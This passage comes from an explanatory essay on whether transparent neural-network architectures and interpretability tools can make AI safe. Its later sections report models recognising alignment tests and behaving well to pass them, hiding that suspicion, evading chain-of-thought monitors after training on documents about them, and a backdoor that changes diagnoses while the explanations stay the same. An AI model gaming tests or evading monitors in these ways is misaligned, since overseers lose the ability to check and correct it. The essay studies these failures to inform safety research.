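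So regulation did almost nothing to encourage readable architectures before 2026, and upcoming regulation will encourage explanations of any kind. This helps explain low adoption, but not why capsules formed no parse tree or why concept scores leaked.

### How information gets around a constraint

None of these causes explains why the interpretable networks' explanations so often failed when researchers tested them. In each case, the designer fixes only the form of an internal variable, such as a score between 0 and 1 or a distance to a stored patch. Training then adjusts the variable within that form to improve the network's answers, whether or not the variable ends up representing what it is named for.

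Forcing a model to rely on a small set of concepts can limit its accuracy. Suppose a model reduces each photograph to five yes-or-no concepts, then uses only those to name one of 200 equally common bird species. Five concepts have 2⁵ = 32 combinations, so the model can give at most 32 different names and will be right at most 32/200 = 16% of the time. Eight concepts would allow 256 combinations, enough for every species to have its own, but only if the birds' real attributes distinguished all 200 species.

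If a model with those five concepts is right 80% of the time, the extra information must have reached its output some other way. The fractional part of a concept score can carry it, and the model may also have a second, unlabelled channel. Training for accuracy encourages the model to use both.

Information can bypass the interpretable parts of these networks in different ways. In prototype networks, the distance to a patch can reflect compression marks as well as feathers. A part-specific filter indicates one position, but the strength of its response can depend on the background. PRISM and Steerling-8B have a residual that carries whatever the readable parts miss. In Anthropic's SoLU models, the added LayerNorm lets weak, mixed signals back through.

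When designers closed the routes by which information could bypass the interpretable features, performance usually fell. SoLU models did worse without LayerNorm, and so did a concept language model trained without a residual. Hard concept bottlenecks, which pass on only "yes" or "no", recovered most of their accuracy only with a more elaborate concept predictor. Weight sparsity is the most extreme case because a weight held at zero carries no information. It also requires by far the most extra compute of any design in the table.

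Capsules are a partial exception. Their routing could vary freely from image to image but mostly didn't. Nearly fixed routes were enough to classify digits correctly and redraw them recognisably, and training never required a parse tree.

### Costly readability and missing readability

The phrase "interpretability tax" suggests that a network becomes readable in exchange for some performance. That describes weight-sparse transformers fairly well. The sacrifice was enormous and most of the network remained obscure, but their circuits were much smaller than those of dense models, and someone who understood one circuit could predict new mistakes. Hard concept bottlenecks also fit this description, provided the labels are good, and so do part-specific filters, which lost a few points of performance in return for a guarantee about position.

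Other designs took on constraints without gaining the interpretability those constraints were meant to provide. CapsNet did not actually form a parse tree, so its poor accuracy on photographs is not evidence of how much accuracy a network with a working parse tree would lose. InfoGAN had no way to ensure that its controls matched the factors people care about. ProtoPNet's pictures were real, but the measure of similarity behind them could differ greatly from a person's.

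A jointly trained concept bottleneck can match an ordinary network, but the match depends on leakage, so it doesn't show that a network can be made readable without losing performance. Steerling-8B's small losses are ambiguous for the same reason. Nobody can tell how much readability the model gained in exchange for them until somebody measures how much its named concepts leak and how often its unlabelled ones determine the choice of word.

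### Whether more money would have helped

Capsules are the best test of whether readable networks lost for lack of investment. Companies have spent vastly more on unconstrained networks, but capsules had a famous inventor and many followers, and the effort to develop them was serious by academic standards. Mitterreiter and colleagues list at least six alternative routing methods, versions that replaced the vectors with matrices or tensors, and others that borrowed dropout and skip connections from ordinary networks. They write that "despite major efforts" nobody had scaled CapsNet to datasets of a reasonable size.

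There is much less evidence about prototype networks. University groups did most of the work, often on the same two datasets of birds and cars, and as of 2025 no prototype network trained on ImageNet was available for others to examine. Ji and colleagues describe the whole field as fragmented, with intuitive designs made for particular tasks. It is quite possible that a well-funded team would have found a better prototype network, and no experiment rules this out.

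Money cannot remove some of the obstacles, though. A larger budget would not let InfoGAN distinguish width and slant from their rotated versions in unlabelled digits, or stop a linear layer from recovering what it needs from random concepts. Mitterreiter's team traced dead capsules to the equations of training, so progress there needed a different design rather than a bigger run. Money can buy labels, faster routines for sparse matrices and fair baselines at full scale. Weight-sparse transformers and Steerling-8B would gain most from these.

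### Additive models and the claim that there is no trade-off

Rudin thinks interpretable models need not be less accurate. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey she led, argues that most methods predict about equally well from tabular data and that even the hardest vision benchmarks are within reach of interpretable models. The claim about tabular data has much better support than the one about vision, which the gaps on ImageNet and Places365 show was too strong.

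The leading example is the explainable boosting machine, or EBM, which Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019), in *InterpretML*, released as part of a free software package from Microsoft. It is an additive model, which means that it gives each input its own function and adds up the results:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Here β₀ is a starting value, x₁ to xₙ are the inputs, and E[y] is the expected outcome. For a yes-or-no question, E[y] is a probability p, and g converts it to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). Training builds each function from many small decision trees. It cycles through the inputs, adjusting one function slightly at a time, for so many rounds that the input order hardly matters. Since each function depends on a single input, a person can view it as a graph. The method can also add functions of two inputs for pairs that matter jointly.

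Suppose a model of a patient's risk starts at −2.0, adds 0.9 for age and 0.6 for blood pressure, and subtracts 0.2 for weight. The total is −0.7, which gives a probability of 1/(1 + e^0.7) ≈ 33%. The calculation consists entirely of these four numbers, none of which comes from an opaque network, and the age term depends only on the recorded age. That term can still mislead, because age may stand in for a related cause that nobody recorded, but everyone can see how the model uses age.

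Researchers outside Microsoft have used EBMs on their own problems. In *Explainable artificial intelligence toward usable and trustworthy computer-aided early diagnosis* (2023), a study on detecting multiple sclerosis from eye scans, an EBM with default settings performed about as well as XGBoost and a random forest, two opaque methods that combine many decision trees. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 readable methods on 216 real datasets. EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula, were among the best at predicting quantities. In that comparison, models built to be as sparse as possible took much longer to train.

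*TabArena* (2025), a wider comparison, shows that EBMs do lose some accuracy. It ranks methods by Elo, the rating system from chess. The table shows each method after tuning and after combining several versions of it. The last column shows how much lower, on average, the best method's error was on each dataset.

| Method | Elo | Seconds to predict 1,000 rows | Gap to the best method |
|---|---|---|---|
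| LightGBM | 1532 | 2.64 | 8.3% |
| CatBoost | 1489 | 0.65 | 7.6% |
| XGBoost | 1446 | 1.69 | 9.1% |
| EBM | 1292 | 0.20 | 14.4% |

A lead of 240 Elo points means that LightGBM should beat the EBM on about 80% of datasets, though the margins are modest. Based on the last column, LightGBM's error is roughly 7% lower, so if the EBM were wrong on 10.0% of cases, LightGBM would be wrong on about 9.3%. Many hospitals or banks might reasonably accept that difference for a model they can read in full, but it is still an overstatement to say that the EBM "matches the best opaque models".

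Additive models do much worse when the outcome depends on several inputs jointly, a limit that *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) also points out. For example, suppose a lamp is on whenever an odd number of three switches are up. If each switch is up half the time, independently of the others, knowing the positions of any two still leaves a 50% chance that the lamp is on. An additive model with functions of one or two inputs will therefore predict 50% for every case, while a small decision tree gets every case right.

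Photographs are full of such dependencies. Whether pixel 4,000 is dark is almost no evidence of whether the picture shows a cat, so a graph for each pixel would be useless for prediction and meaningless to a reader. An additive model could instead take features from a neural network, but then its inputs would lack the fixed meanings that made it readable. Additive models work on tables because people have already done the hard work of choosing meaningful features to record, such as age and blood pressure.

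Tables were also the one common kind of data where ordinary deep networks had no great advantage, and that is changing. *TabAbax* (2026), a report on a model pretrained for tables, includes a newer TabArena ranking of 99 methods on 51 datasets. Kumo-Tabular, using default settings, ranked first and won 95% of its comparisons, while LightGBM won 52% even after tuning and ensembling.

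## What the record implies for building safe AI from transparent architectures

Some researchers hope to make AI safe by building it from networks that people can read. If a system's structure showed its goals and reasoning, developers could find dangerous goals before releasing it. The plan depends on networks being both readable and powerful enough for companies to want them, and the designs of the past 15 years are the best evidence on whether they can be.

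### Why behaviour is not enough

Developers mostly judge a model by what it does in tests, which is misleading if the model can tell it is being tested. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how, in 2025, Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests on a new model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. A model with aims its developers would reject would have the same reason to behave well until its release.

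Reading the model's plans directly would avoid this problem. Post-hoc tools might do that too, but Madsen and colleagues object that these tools explain a model that nobody trained to be explained. A classifier trained on the model's activations may find information that the model never uses, and a feature from a sparse autoencoder may help reconstruct an activation without matching any step in the model's computation.

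In a readable design, the explanation is part of the calculation. Suppose a concept bottleneck worked exactly as intended and included "plans to deceive the user" among its concepts. Any such plan could then affect the output only through that concept. Searching an ordinary network can't give this assurance, because a dangerous plan may exist even if the search doesn't find it. Inspectors would also know where to look in every new model of the same design.

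### Three proposals

In 2023 Conjecture, an AI company in London, proposed *cognitive emulation*, which meant building systems that reason roughly as people do and within known limits, so that someone could explain step by step why a system did what it did. The company aimed to minimise the abilities that nobody could account for, though it did not expect to remove them all. The plan requires the steps between components to be readable, even if some components are ordinary networks with limited abilities.

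Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in the same year for *provably safe systems*, which would come with a mathematical proof that they meet human-written requirements. Their plan relies on the fact that an answer can be hard to find but easy to check. It takes some searching to find two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051, but a single multiplication confirms that 83 and 97 are right. A small, trusted program could likewise check a proof found by an untrusted AI. Tegmark and Omohundro suggested training a neural network on a task, extracting what it had learned into ordinary computer code, and proving things about the code. The original network can be opaque because people would run the extracted code instead, but extracting that code depends on post-hoc interpretation.

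In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues described a more general version called *guaranteed safe AI*. It combines a world model that describes how actions affect the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks a proposed action or program against both. An opaque network could make the proposals, but people need to be able to examine the world model and the specification. A proof that a drone will avoid a hospital doesn't protect the hospital if the map shows it on the wrong street.

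Only cognitive emulation needs something close to a transparent architecture, so the failures of capsules and concept bottlenecks are weak evidence against the two plans based on proofs. Those plans are difficult instead because they require describing the world accurately enough and defining harm mathematically.

### What readability may cost

Reading a system's aims from its architecture can make AI safe only under four conditions. The disadvantage of a readable design must not grow with scale. Training must not make the labels on the readable parts inaccurate. Those parts must cover what matters for safety, such as plans and intentions, not only topics. The leading developers must also adopt the design.

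For the cost, take an imaginary training run that costs $500 million and lasts 90 days.

| Computation needed | Cost | Time on the same chips |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | $500 million | 90 days |
| 4% more | $520 million | 94 days |
| 100 times as much | $50 billion | About 25 years |

If a transparent architecture added $20 million to the cost of a $500 million training run, a company that cared about safety could easily pay it. But OpenAI's lowest estimate for weight-sparse transformers is a hundredfold increase in cost, at which $500 million would buy only a model that normally costs $5 million to train.

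Steerling-8B seems to be near the cheap end, since its concept module holds 4% of its parameters. But a constraint can also make a model worse, which the parameter share doesn't measure. In Guide Labs' small-scale experiments, the error of ordinary next-token models fell in proportion to C^−0.06, where C is compute. At that rate, a developer would need about 18% more compute to cancel a 1% rise in error (1.01^(1/0.06) ≈ 1.18). Cancelling a 3% rise would take 64% more compute, or about $320 million in the example.

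Weight-sparse transformers clearly fail this condition at present. Capsule networks failed it too, because they got worse with more layers. Concept modules may meet it. PRISM, the prototype language model, is harder to place because it trained at nearly normal speed but needed far more text on one dataset. Yutong Gao and colleagues point out that researchers have tested most readable language-model designs only at small or moderate scale.

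### Labels under pressure

The second condition has the worst record. Joint training made the scores in concept bottleneck models encode bird species. Prototype networks learned to rely on image compression artifacts while displaying matching wings as their explanation. In both cases, the labels became less accurate because this improved the models' answers.

Safety work would add more direct pressure. If developers see the concept "deceiving the user" become active and train the model to keep its activation low, the model can do so by becoming honest or by deceiving people in a way that the concept does not register, perhaps using unlabelled concepts, of which Steerling-8B has 101,196. The training penalty is equally low either way. The closest existing test is Baniecki and Biecek's backdoor attack on the prototype network PIP-Net, which changed diagnoses while leaving the explanations almost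 the same.

Developers could try to avoid this by never training on the readings and using them only to check finished models. This is a sensible precaution, but it protects less when more of the candidate models are dangerous. A company might keep training new models until one passes a check that accepts every safe model and catches 95% of dangerous ones. If half of its models are dangerous, then out of 1,000 candidates, 500 safe and 25 dangerous ones would pass, so about 5% of those that pass would be dangerous. If 99% are dangerous, the same check would pass 10 safe models and about 50 dangerous ones, and the company would probably release a dangerous one.

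Weight-sparse transformers are in a better position here because they have no labels for training to corrupt. But people have to supply the meanings afterwards, and the kind of spurious circuit that Drori found may mislead them.

### Topics and intentions

Even an accurate label is of little use to inspectors if it describes the wrong thing. Guide Labs' library includes a short list of alignment-related categories, but it consists mostly of subjects such as machine learning, and all its labels come from human-written text. A "deception" concept learned this way would presumably respond to a spy novel but might not respond to a false figure the model put in a spreadsheet. To find a dangerous plan, inspectors need to know what the model is trying to bring about and whether it would act differently if nobody were watching. Such a plan may extend over thousands of tokens, whereas Steerling-8B's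 concepts account for the score of one token at a time, and only in the last step of the calculation.

Weight-sparse transformers are the most promising on this point. Their circuits include the steps between input and output, and researchers used the bracket circuit to predict mistakes they had not yet seen. But these circuits complete short pieces of Python in models too weak to have plans that anyone would worry about. The image designs provide almost no evidence either way, because recognising a hooked beak doesn't require a network to represent an intention.

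### Whether developers would adopt them

A transparent design makes only the systems built with it safer. If one leading company adopts it and falls behind, its customers may move to a competitor with opaque models, and most people will then be using opaque models.

No leading developer is known to have built its main models with a transparent architecture. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team wrote that inherently interpretable models had made some progress, but that it saw no signs of the techniques becoming cheap enough for the most capable models. Steerling-8B, released in 2026, partly addresses this concern, but a matched comparison at larger scale would address it much better.

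Developers' interest in reading ordinary networks is easier to find. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks in 2026 about acquiring or partnering with Goodfire, an interpretability startup. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher who thinks ordinary networks are already readable.

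### Reading ordinary networks after training

The alternative to transparent architectures is to keep the best-performing ones and try to learn to read them. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, credits Chris Olah with one of the first truly systematic attempts to do this. According to a 2019 account by Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher, Olah suspected that weak networks have confused concepts, that better ones may have crisp concepts people recognise, and that only much stronger ones may have concepts alien to us. If he was right, there is a range in which networks become easier to read as their performance improves.

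Sparse autoencoders became the main tool of this programme after 2023. An autoencoder takes a model's activations x, turns them into a much longer list of features f, and rebuilds the activations from the features:

f = ReLU(Ax + b)  and  x̂ = Bf + c

Training adjusts A, B, b and c to minimise |x − x̂|² + λ Σ fᵢ. The first term penalises reconstruction error, and the second keeps most features at zero. Researchers hoped each feature would stand for one concept.

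The rebuilt activations never exactly match the originals, and the error matters more than it seems to. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that running a language model on x̂ instead of x at a single layer usually makes it perform as badly as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Neel Nanda, who leads the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, replied that converting a drop in performance into an equivalent amount of compute is hard to do well. Still, the estimate suggests that a fully readable version of an ordinary model may need about as much compute as a weight-sparse model to reach the same performance. Researchers avoid this penalty by leaving the original model running and reading the features on the side, but then the part they can't read still affects the output.

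In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind also tested whether sparse autoencoders were useful for a practical task, detecting harmful intent in requests to Gemma 2, a model with 9 billion parameters. They trained detectors on 4,046 requests and tested them on 3,850 others, with unfamiliar *jailbreaks*, tricks for getting a model to comply. Some harmless requests looked harmful, such as a request for synonyms of the words in a dangerous question.

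The simplest detector was a *linear probe*, a weighted sum of the model's activations with weights learned from labelled examples. It was almost perfect, even on unfamiliar jailbreaks. A detector that used the best single feature from a sparse autoencoder could not fit even the training examples. A detector that used about 20 features did well on familiar kinds of request but clearly worse on new ones. A linear probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations also did worse on new requests, so the autoencoder had probably discarded information the task needed.

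Smith and colleagues had expected the opposite, since a detector made of a few meaningful features ought to be harder to fool. One possible reason is that the model has no single concept of harmful intent and the probe combines many other concepts. That would be a problem for any plan that depends on a readable "intention" variable, whether developers build it in or look for it afterwards. The features' one use here was to reveal that the harmful and harmless examples differed in irrelevant formatting, such as whether a request ended in brackets.

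*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods could also do much of this work, including spotting irrelevant patterns and poor-quality data. In 2026 Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained autoencoders with versions that had some parts fixed at random values. The random versions scored nearly as well on common tests of interpretability, much as random concepts had worked nearly as well as sensible ones in concept bottlenecks. A good score on those tests is therefore poor evidence that the model uses the features an autoencoder finds.

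The strongest results in favour of interpreting models that weren't designed for it come from circuit tracing, which links features in different layers to show how a model reached a particular answer. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers used it to show that a commercial Claude model planned ahead in a small way when writing a rhyming couplet, picking a possible rhyme before it began the second line. They also reported that the method gave satisfying explanations for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

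### The claim that neurons were readable all along

In October 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* challenged an assumption behind both bets. Cammarata had helped find the evidence that first persuaded many researchers that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons, and he now thinks they misread it. In one famous example, a car feature in InceptionV1 seemed to spread into neurons for dogs, supposedly so that later neurons could recover it, but he found that nothing in the network does.

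Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 at the same size and on the same data, but with ordinary, newer improvements that help deep layers learn. The share of neurons in the last layer that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99% to 100%.

For the language model Qwen3-32B, he looked separately at what makes each neuron positive and what makes it negative. He estimates that roughly 90% of these "poles" have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Many of the apparent mixtures had developed from a single earlier job. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself".

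If Cammarata is right, superposition is a much smaller obstacle than Elhage's team supposed, and there is less reason to use special activation functions or sparse weights. It would also mean that readability can improve as a by-product of changes made for performance, as Olah had hoped. But Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, his percentages depend on how strong a response must be to count, and his employer has a commercial interest in the answer.

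testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, discusses a related Goodfire result. Silencing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one kind of model raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. By the scaling law used above, though, a rise of 2.9% is like losing more than a third of the training compute, so the weak activations may be doing a good deal of work. The same post recalls that researchers took up this kind of interpretability partly to anticipate unexpected behaviour. A description of a neuron that fits ordinary text may fail in just the unusual situations that safety researchers worry about. And knowing what every neuron responds to is still some way from knowing what the model intends.

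### From full understanding to practical use

The two best-known corporate teams in this field have both given up complete understanding as their main goal. Google DeepMind's team was disappointed with the progress of attempts, including its own, to reverse-engineer whole networks. In December 2025 it announced that it would instead judge methods by whether they help with specific safety problems. It also recommends trying the simplest method first.

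Its leading example is the repair of the Sonnet 4.5 tests. By comparing the model's activations on two contrasting prompts, Anthropic's researchers found a direction that corresponded to recognising a test. When they subtracted this direction while the model ran, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to roughly 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple technique. The result needs some care, because changing a model's activations can itself cause odd behaviour, but the original score of 0% was clearly unreliable.

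Anthropic's interpretability team changed course during 2026, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). It used to concentrate on breaking models down into interpretable components and describing how these interact. It now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting misaligned reasoning that a model does not write down and finding the causes of misbehaviour that has already occurred.

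The tools for interpreting models have also changed. Anthropic has trained Claude to translate its internal activations into readable text. A 2026 research digest, *ai safety at the frontier paper highlights of may and june*, reports that this method revealed that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested during a pre-release audit but did not say so. The Jacobian lens lists the concepts present at a middle layer by estimating how small changes there would affect the model's later output. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved it by grouping similar activations and discarding the groups that gave poor readings. Sparse autoencoders remain in use, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) still describes them as valuable.

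By the same four conditions, post-hoc methods do well on cost and adoption, because developers can apply them to the models they already have. They have also found a few things closer to plans and intentions than anything in a concept library. But they are no better than transparent architectures at providing a guarantee. A translation of activations into text may be fluent but wrong, and developers who trained a model against such translations would again risk teaching the model to evade them.

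### Written reasoning

The most widely used readable part of an AI system today is the reasoning that models write before they answer, known as the *chain of thought*. It spread because it raised performance. In 2022, Google researchers reported that a large language model's score on a set of school mathematics problems rose from about 18% to 57% when they showed it worked examples that led it to write out its steps.

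Written reasoning helps because each word becomes part of the input for the next one, so the text works like scratch paper. When a problem needs more steps than the network can do in one pass, the network has to write down some of the intermediate results. This makes the text most informative on hard tasks, including any long and complicated scheme. Text can also express any plan that words can describe, which no fixed list of concepts can do.

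A model's written reasoning has known faults as an explanation of its answer. Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that models given examples in which the right answer was always "(A)" became more likely to choose "(A)", but their written reasoning almost never mentioned the pattern. The network's layers are a side channel because they can reach a conclusion that the text doesn't contain.

Models seem to be doing more of their reasoning without writing it out. Lindsey writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Training can also make the written reasoning less honest. The digest of May and June describes experiments in which models learned to evade monitors after training on documents about how the monitors worked.

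Written reasoning therefore meets the conditions on cost and adoption better than any of the seven designs, but it fails for the same reason as concept bottlenecks, because nothing forces the readable part to carry all the information. Developers can slow the decline in readability by not rewarding or punishing what the model writes there, but reasoning that is readable now may not stay readable.

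### Compromises between the two bets

One compromise is to build small readable models to help study large opaque ones, as OpenAI's researchers suggest with their bridges between sparse and dense transformers. At 100 times the cost of ordinary training, a sparse model that matches a $500,000 ordinary model would cost $50 million. That is a tenth of the cost of the $500 million run, and the results might apply to several models. However, this approach works only if the small model shares the behaviour being studied. Google DeepMind's team notes that signs of scheming and awareness of tests appeared only as models became more capable, so a small model may not show either.

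Another option is to add a partial constraint to standard training. CoCoMix trains a new language model to predict both the next token and concepts that a sparse autoencoder has found in an existing model. The new model then uses the predicted concepts in its calculations. This avoids hand-made labels and a full bottleneck, but any faults in the autoencoder's concepts can carry over to the new model.

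Mixture-of-experts models may offer an easier starting point, because developers already use them to save computation. In these models a router sends each token to a few of many small networks, called experts. Developers normally design the router to spread tokens evenly across the experts, so an expert need not have a recognisable subject. Some researchers have tried to give the experts clearer roles by dividing them into hundreds of thousands of narrow units or making the router take account of the task. This can leave some experts with too little training, a problem similar to the dead capsules in capsule networks.

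Readable designs and post-hoc tools can also check each other. Gao and colleagues suggest using post-hoc tools to stress-test models that are supposed to be interpretable. Steerling-8B is an obvious candidate, since a classifier trained on its concept activations could measure how much information they carry beyond the concepts they are meant to represent.

None of these compromises offers the guarantee that made transparent architectures attractive. Nanda, who once hoped to reverse-engineer models completely, now defends a lower standard. As Wiblin summarised his view in a 2025 interview, identifying 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should be enough to "muddle through", provided that developers combine it with other safeguards. That is reasonable if the missed concepts are random, but much less reassuring if training has caused the dangerous concepts to be among those missed.
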